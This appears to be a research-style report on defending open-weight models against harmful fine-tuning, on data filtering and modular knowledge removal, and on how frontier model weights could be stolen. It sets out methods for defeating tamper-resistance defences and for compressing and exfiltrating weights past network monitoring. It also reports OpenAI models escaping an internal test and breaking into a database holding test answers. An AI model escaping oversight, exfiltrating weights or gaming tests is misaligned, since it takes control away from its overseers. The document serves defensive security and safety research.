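
If retraining eventually breaks every defence, a developer could still try to delay this for a very long time. Rosati and colleagues worked out how long the delay can be.

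Training lowers a quantity called the loss, ℒ, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss, ∇ℒ, and moves the weights θ a short way downhill. How far it can safely move depends on how sharply the surface curves. The curvature constant L is the smallest number for which

‖∇ℒ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖

for any two settings of the weights θ and θ′. In words, the slope never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If L is large, a long step is likely to overshoot the valley and land higher up on the other side, so the safe step length is about 1/L.

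For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only slopes is due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. It guarantees a loss within ε of the lowest possible value once the number of steps k satisfies

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1

Here θ₀ denotes the released weights and θ* the weights the attacker wants to reach. The attacker decides how small ε has to be. A capable model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ* have failed, so the defender can only try to change L.

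Suppose the curvature L is 50, the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is 1 and ε is 0.01. Then 2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the attacker needs at least 99 steps for the guarantee. Because this minimum grows roughly with the square root of L, the defender has to make L 10,000 times larger to raise it about 100-fold, to 9,999 steps.

The formula is only a guide, since the loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped and an attacker might do better than the guarantee. In practice, the defence depends on making L so high that the safe step is too short to register in the computer's arithmetic and any longer step wrecks the model.

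Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It multiplies the strongest components of a few of the model's weight matrices by a huge factor and compensates elsewhere, so that the model's outputs stay the same. With a factor of 10,000, attempts to restore biology knowledge in a Llama model that had been trained to forget it broke the model within 10 to 13 steps on average, at every speed they tried. The defence itself changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than about one percentage point, even with a factor of a billion. However, SpecDef blocks all retraining, including retraining by honest users.

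This defence also fails against someone who understands it. Rosati and colleagues proved that if a defender raises the largest of these values to *M*, an adversary can reduce it to the *m*-th root of *M* by making the model *m* times as large. Tripling the model's size reduces a million to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. The computation the adversary needs therefore grows only in proportion to the model's size, while the defender has to multiply *M* repeatedly to keep up. In a test on a small model with 360 million weights, undoing a factor of 100,000 took about a fourfold increase in size. Undoing a factor of 10 million took about a tenfold increase, and each training step then lasted 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

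The theorem applies to defences that slow training down in this way, which under Rosati and colleagues' assumptions means acting on the weight matrices. SpecDef could still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money. A tenfold increase would be a serious expense for a model the size of Kimi K3, although only one well-funded holder would have to pay it before sharing the result. The theorem doesn't cover defences that don't depend on the speed of training. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at encryption and at hardware that can verify what it is running.

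A developer can't prove that a model will resist retraining just by showing that dangerous information has been completely removed from it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which the released model's internal activity contains no information about the forbidden task, yet the model can learn the task in a single training step. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show that real models would relearn as quickly.

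### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Most defences share a more basic weakness, which is that they make narrow assumptions about what an attacker will do. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and found this weakness in each. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights or internal activity, and some against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the patterns that harmful requests produce in the model at the time of release, or make the model lose ability when it learns harmful behaviour. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train the model until the defence's assumptions no longer hold.

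To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps, at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

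Even a small increase counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was only 0.022. The defence held in one combination, where a method called VAA kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but VAA had already reduced the model's score on a set of general tests from 0.664 to 0.425. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that had also become less capable. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with a single harmful dataset, so the exact figures could change, but the overall pattern is unlikely to because it was so consistent across models and methods.

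One response is to simulate much longer attacks during training. This takes a lot of compute with TAR, which has to simulate a new attack for every adjustment. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called Patcher that needs less. Patcher runs one simulated attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights. It trains the model for up to 1,000 steps to keep refusing even with that change added, then simulates a new attack. Patcher took 2.25 hours in the main experiment, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. A version that runs the attacks and the training at the same time took 1.55 hours.

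The table below shows the share of harmful requests that a model with 1.5 billion weights answered after a real attack of 2,000 steps. Each column shows a different source of the attacker's harmful examples. Patcher had trained against other examples from BeaverTails, but none from the other two collections.

| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
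| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Patcher's 18.2% is a real improvement, and it held against an attack several times longer than the ones it had trained on. But the advantage shrank to a few points when the attacker used Toxic-DPO, and the protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but further increases helped less, so more computing power alone probably won't remove the remaining weakness. TAR, one of the two defences that showed some benefit in TamperBench, came last here and did worse than ordinary safety training, which is another reason to distrust any single test.

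A developer must choose the length and content of the simulated attacks before release, so an attacker can later retrain the model for longer or on different data. If the model had never learned a dangerous subject, the attacker would at least have to supply the knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider data filtering the more durable approach for whole fields of science and engineering.

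## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of the weights?

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, while refusal training and unlearning try to stop it from using what it has already learned. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls the protection from filtering uniquely durable, because nobody can reactivate a capability that was never there. But anyone who has the weights can still train the capability in, so the strength of the protection depends on how expensive that training is.

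### How Deep Ignorance filtered a model's training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the best-known test of filtering. (O'Brien and Casper also wrote the survey that rates filtering as more durable than other safeguards, so the survey is not an independent endorsement.) They worked on knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of exam questions that are harmless in themselves but cover neighbouring subjects. The work had four steps:

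1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 91.6% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
2. A classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then read each flagged document and return it to the training data if it was harmless.
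3. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion were of higher quality and more specialised.
4. They compared these models with an identical one trained on unfiltered data.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% there. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, which is too little to be a reason for a developer to avoid filtering.

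The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Measuring what they didn't know was harder, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option exam. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version of the exam in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

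### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of those added safeguards, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the missing subject.

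Training for 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented chips, and treat it as enough to reverse the filtering. Their estimate assumes that whoever holds the weights already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with its exam questions, had cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody has worked out how good such a collection would have to be, and much of what a filter removes was public to begin with.

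Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in a field where the omitted data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effects of a mutation. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. To test how well filtering works, Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

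The filtering worked at first. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all the lost performance. Retraining the largest model cost between $47 and $79. Most of the sequences are in public databases, so someone with the weights would pay little or nothing for them. These tests measured how well the models predict viral proteins, but did not measure whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

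The computation needed to restore a model rose somewhat faster than its size. A model with 3 billion weights took roughly 30 to 80 times as much as one with 150 million, which is a twentieth as large. Maiwald and colleagues think that the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the same rate held for a model with 3 trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3, restoring it would cost somewhere between $100,000 and $2 million. That is a very rough extrapolation from one kind of model to another, but it suggests that the cost would stop most individuals and few states or large criminal groups.

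A developer might make missing knowledge harder to restore by training against a subject as well as leaving it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. When they then retrained a model with 1 billion weights on medical papers, it needed more than 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered text did. If good text on a subject is scarce, having to find 20 times as much could be a bigger obstacle than the extra computing. But when O'Brien and colleagues taught their filtered models false biology, the models' scores on the dangerous subject often went up. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

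Someone with the weights may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, even though they had not learned the subject in training. The questions were easy for any non-expert who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could do an expert's work from a collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. This is less reassuring for a frontier model, which can search for hundreds of papers and explain them to someone who would not have understood them alone.

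Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model handles a dangerous subject, even when the information is in the prompt. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

### GRAM: knowledge in removable modules

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. A vaccine laboratory needs much of the virology that a cautious developer would remove. To serve both the laboratory and the public, the developer would have to train two frontier models, and training even one is extremely expensive.

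Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from a single training run. The software company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026 under the name GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. In every layer of the network, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer computes

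h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input and h_out is its output. E_core is the ordinary part of the layer, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The developer separates the knowledge by controlling which weights learn from which text. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the other three modules take no part. The virology module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only part of the time. If the developer lets the core learn from it more often, the model becomes better at virology, but more of the virology knowledge ends up outside the module. When the text is general, the core always learns, and the software sometimes switches on a module at random so that the model's general abilities don't depend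 on whether any module is on.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of what the model learned about virology. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, whereas filtering would need 16 separate runs.

Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio", which compares a model with a baseline trained on everything:

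compute ratio = training the baseline needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ the baseline's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. In a first test on children's stories, a model with 26 million weights scored 0.95 on average on the topics the developer kept, against 0.96 with filtering. It scored 0.61 on one deleted topic, and a model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65. Neither score is close to zero because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English.

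The second test used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering, and better when half the training data had no subject labels, as would often happen in practice. In that case, the deleted subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering lets unlabelled virology into the general data, whereas in GRAM much of it seems to collect in the module that already specialises in virology.

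There is less evidence that GRAM withstands retraining. Roland and colleagues retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But O'Brien and colleagues had retrained on roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the knowledge.

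The third test used models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind its own full-data baseline without the virology module, and the less it recovered after retraining. But the baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects removed from them. Whether a model can help make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a large enough model might still be dangerous with the module deleted.

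Nobody has tried GRAM on a frontier model, and Roland and colleagues do not know how it would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no Claude model uses it, and the company isn't sure that any ever will.

GRAM was designed mainly for closed services, which could switch modules on for approved customers. A developer that published the weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first, since anyone with the weights could switch those modules on. The developer would probably keep a complete copy for its trusted users, and a leak or theft of that copy would release all the modules.

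### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

Moonshot tried a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from two parts of the training data and kept the general programming material. One part was the text for mid-training, a stage that follows the main training. The other was the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

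The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the removals scored 90.5%. Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that push the frontier of hacking ability forward. A company can meet that standard while releasing a very dangerous model, as long as somebody else's closed model is more dangerous.

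Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a weaker test of filtering than Deep Ignorance. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has the same base as Kimi K3, and most of the differences come from later training. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training. The removals came after that stage, so the model still had whatever the base had learned about hacking from general text. The 81.0% figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone retrained it.

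Even a filter applied from the start might be less effective against hacking than against virology. Much of what makes virology dangerous is exact information about particular organisms, which general biology doesn't supply and only a small share of all documents contains. In the protein experiments, too, models needed data on a family of viruses to predict it well, and did not generalize from other families.

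Hacking depends much more on a general skill. A security flaw is usually a programming mistake, and to find one, a model has to understand what a program does and how that differs from what its author meant. Programmers need the same understanding to fix ordinary bugs, so a model trained to program very well can become an excellent hacker even if the developer removes every hacking manual from its training data. This probably explains much of what happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that it received much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task, and that its hacking score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed the hacking tasks. Some hacking material may also have slipped through and raised the score.

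Kimi K3 is some evidence that dangerous knowledge can be left out. It was strong at programming but weak at hacking. NIST reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data contained few examples of such work. If so, those filters held back Kimi K3's hacking while its programming improved. The advantage lasted about three months, until the next version.

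GRAM's results don't settle whether dangerous knowledge can be left out of the weights. Its cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so developers don't know exactly what to remove.

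### Missing knowledge is different from good aims

A model without knowledge of virology can still have bad aims, and filtering training data seems much less effective at changing aims than at removing facts. Other researchers had trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models whose training data included it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group of these models themselves and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against retraining either.

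They suggest that scientific facts are precise, so a model can learn them only from the few documents that contain them. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise information and can arise from almost any text about people. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both the success with biology and the failure with toxic text.

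Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more hopeful. They propose training models on fewer stories in which AI systems turn against people, in case models learn to act the same way. Developers could also remove writing about how they test and monitor their models, which might leave a badly aligned model less able to deceive them. Rathi and Radford expect their results on dangerous knowledge to carry over to these uses, but their experiments were only about knowledge. Someone with the weights could also put a description of the tests back into the prompt, as they could with biology.

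The dangers of losing control of a model also come mostly from abilities that its developer wants it to have. To escape supervision or copy itself to other computers, a model would need to plan, write programs and persuade people. Customers pay for all of these abilities, so a developer could not filter them out and still have a product.

Even if filtering did give a model good aims, someone holding the weights could change them after release. A holder who wants to teach a filtered model virology needs text that is hard to find or expensive to produce, but teaching it bad aims doesn't require rare text. Ten harmful examples have been enough to strip a model of its refusals, and anyone can write ten examples of the conduct they want.

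## How could a frontier model leak from one datacentre?

Learned refusals and gaps in a model's knowledge don't reliably survive retraining, so the developer of a dangerous model has to keep other people from getting the weights at all. A single failure is enough, because the weights are a computer file and anyone who copies it can easily make more copies. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the leak.

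### Why one copy is enough

A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips that run the model have to compute on the decrypted weights, because computing on encrypted ones is far too slow for a large model. Every group of machines that runs the model therefore needs a copy it can read.

A thief who gets such a copy needs little else. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the thief would also need the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's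 Gemini Ultra.

The risk grows with the number of places that hold the weights. Suppose that each datacentre has a 2% chance per year of losing them. (This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.) A model kept at one site then has a 2% yearly risk. For a model served from 20 sites, the formula for "at least one" gives

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%

Over ten years, the risk is 18% with one site and 98% with 20.

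Real sites are not independent, because they run the same software, buy from the same suppliers and admit many of the same staff. A single flaw might expose all of them at once. If half of each site's risk came from a shared flaw and half from local ones, the yearly risk for 20 sites would be about 19% instead of 33%. Attackers also choose their targets, so if a partner company with weaker security runs one of the sites, they will concentrate on that one, and the total risk will depend more on the worst site than on the average. But a failed attempt at one site can alert staff at the others.

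A model kept at one site can still exist in many copies. A busy datacentre runs many at once, and developers also keep backups and research versions. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one route by which a model could leak. Using a single site also hurts a developer commercially, because customers expect the service to be always online. RAND notes that this expectation limits how far a developer can isolate its models.

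### Which attackers could do it

RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, security firms and national security agencies. It identified 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets. It also defined five classes of attacker by the resources they can put into one operation.

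| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with some expertise, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Lone professionals | One capable person, for weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Crime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, for months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4. States, standard operations | 100 people, for a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
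| 5. States, top priorities | 1,000 people, for years | $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

RAND put insiders in the third class with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise than a gang, but they already have access.

The experts then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The table below shows the score for the most promising vector in each of RAND's nine categories.

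| Category | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing staff accounts and passwords | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access controls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the access controls | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Weaknesses specific to AI systems | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
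| Physical access | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

None of the 38 attack vectors gives amateurs at least a 60% chance of success. Two do for lone professionals, 13 for crime groups and insiders, 18 for standard state operations, and 29 for top-priority state operations. The two kinds of state operation differ most in methods that involve people and buildings, such as getting an agent hired. A developer can therefore keep out most hackers by carrying out ordinary security measures well, but those measures won't stop an employee who takes a bribe.

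Each score covers a single step of a theft from an average technology company with only basic security. A real theft would usually need several steps, and a well-defended developer should resist them better, so the scores are not the probability that a theft succeeds. But each score is for one attempt, and RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. The experts agreed fairly closely on the scores for weaker attackers and much less on those for states.

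RAND warned that its scores could be too low, since states probably have methods that outside experts have never seen. The scores also date from 2024. Anyone can now download a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the first two classes of attacker can probably do more than they could then.

RAND's experts worried about insiders in general, and AI gives an insider new options. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and that a malicious employee could get a company's own AI to hand over its weights. A model might also act without such an employee. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Transformer, the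 database the models broke into held answers to the test they were taking.

### How long would the copying take?

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
- at 100 megabits a second, 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours
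- at 1 megabit a second, 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The size of the weights file protects it only if the developer limits how fast data can leave the datacentre or notices an unusual transfer. It protects even less against someone who can reach the machines in person with a portable drive.

A very popular service can't limit its total outgoing data enough to keep the model file in and still answer its customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text a day. That is only 240,000 bits per user, but 3 terabytes a day for the whole service, which is more than the size of the trillion-weight model. So the service also has to check that the outgoing data is what it appears to be.

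Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who faces both defences. The thief has already broken into the machines that run the model and can read the weights, which in practice might be the hardest part. The only way out is over the network, concealed in the service's ordinary output. The time needed, in days, is

T = M ÷ (c × R)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and R is the number of bits the thief can send out unnoticed per day. If the defender has a probability p of detecting the thief on any given day, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

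They set M for a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly their picture of GPT-4, and p at 0.1%. R depends on what the service sends to its users, since pictures and sound involve far more data than text. With the highest values of R that they consider and a 32-fold reduction in size, their formula gives these results:

| What users receive | Time at full size | Chance of finishing undetected | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of finishing undetected |
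|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |

If a service sends only text, a thief who uses compression would probably succeed, but has no realistic chance without it. If the same machines also send images or voice, the thief has a good chance even without compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the machines that hold the weights physically separate from those that send images and sound to users, which would limit the thief to the speeds in the first row.

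The results depend heavily on p, the defender's daily chance of noticing the theft, which Brown and colleagues say varies widely with the situation. If p were 1%, the thief's chance of success in the compressed, text-only case would fall from 83% to 15%. The model leaves out the possibility that sending more data makes detection more likely. It also omits the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which might attract attention.

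### How small can a thief make the file?

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed model has to work immediately and run fast, which limits the reduction to about fourfold. A thief needs neither, so they could compress the model further, even if this damaged it badly, as long as some further training repaired it afterwards.

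Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family. They compressed the weights far more than usual, restored them and retrained the damaged models. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
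| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed 14-fold, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. Repairing the model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of its original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

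The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when shrunk 11-fold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may fully explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm that. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the restored weights matched the originals numerically, and did not test whether the restored model could still answer questions.

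It is therefore uncertain how far a thief could compress a frontier model. The reductions in the table also start from 16 bits per weight, and many models already use fewer. Kimi K3's published file uses only about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 would shrink it about fourfold, which would still cut a four-month theft to about one month.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. In one, they trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but the compressed file took up just 3% to 10% more space, which is trivial compared with the 14-fold reduction from compression.

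Another defence is to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed this in 2023, along with a way for a thief to undo it. In the tests, undoing it took little effort for a single layer but looked much harder for a whole model, so the defence might delay a thief.

The quickest defence to add was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records which datacentre a copy came from and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after some further training, though Brown and colleagues did not try to remove it deliberately. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it can show which of 20 sites leaked, provided the developer can examine the stolen copy. The developer couldn't do that if a state used the model in secret.

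### Which models have leaked so far?

The best-known leak happened after Meta shared its language model LLaMA with selected researchers, and did not involve a break-in at a datacentre. Meta began sharing the model in February 2023, approving researchers case by case. Early in March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported at the time. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Some later accounts say the model was Llama 2, but both news reports and a June 2023 letter to Meta from two US senators name the original LLaMA.

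Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that anyone in the world could now use the model without oversight, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office. Better security at Meta's datacentres would not have helped, because Meta itself had sent the weights to approved researchers, each of whom was in effect another site that could leak them.

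RAND counts one certain case, and "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The arguable second case was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a developer or its host. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying models through industrial-scale distillation, not of taking weight files.

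The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders usually remain undetected for years, and most of the models worth stealing have not existed that long. American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft had all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches. AI developers are unlikely to be much harder to break into than all of these. However, it is unlikely that anyone has stolen a leading closed model and published it, because people would have noticed.

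### Why training methods are even harder to guard

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, the knowledge of how to make them could leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to this problem, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new network design or a better way to select training data.

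These methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

Weights are large, and a developer can keep them on a few servers. A method may be simple enough to explain in a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Participants in the workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

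Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing methods. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and anyone who can see a researcher's screen. Glimpsing a screen might be enough to steal a method, but for weights it could at most be a small step in a larger operation. The experts considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI coding assistant, if it can read all of the company's code, might also reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

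The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. This hinders research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures to resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, including on-site living quarters, travel limits and a ban on remote work. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would be very disruptive and that nothing weaker would be enough, but they disagreed about whether the measures were worth it.

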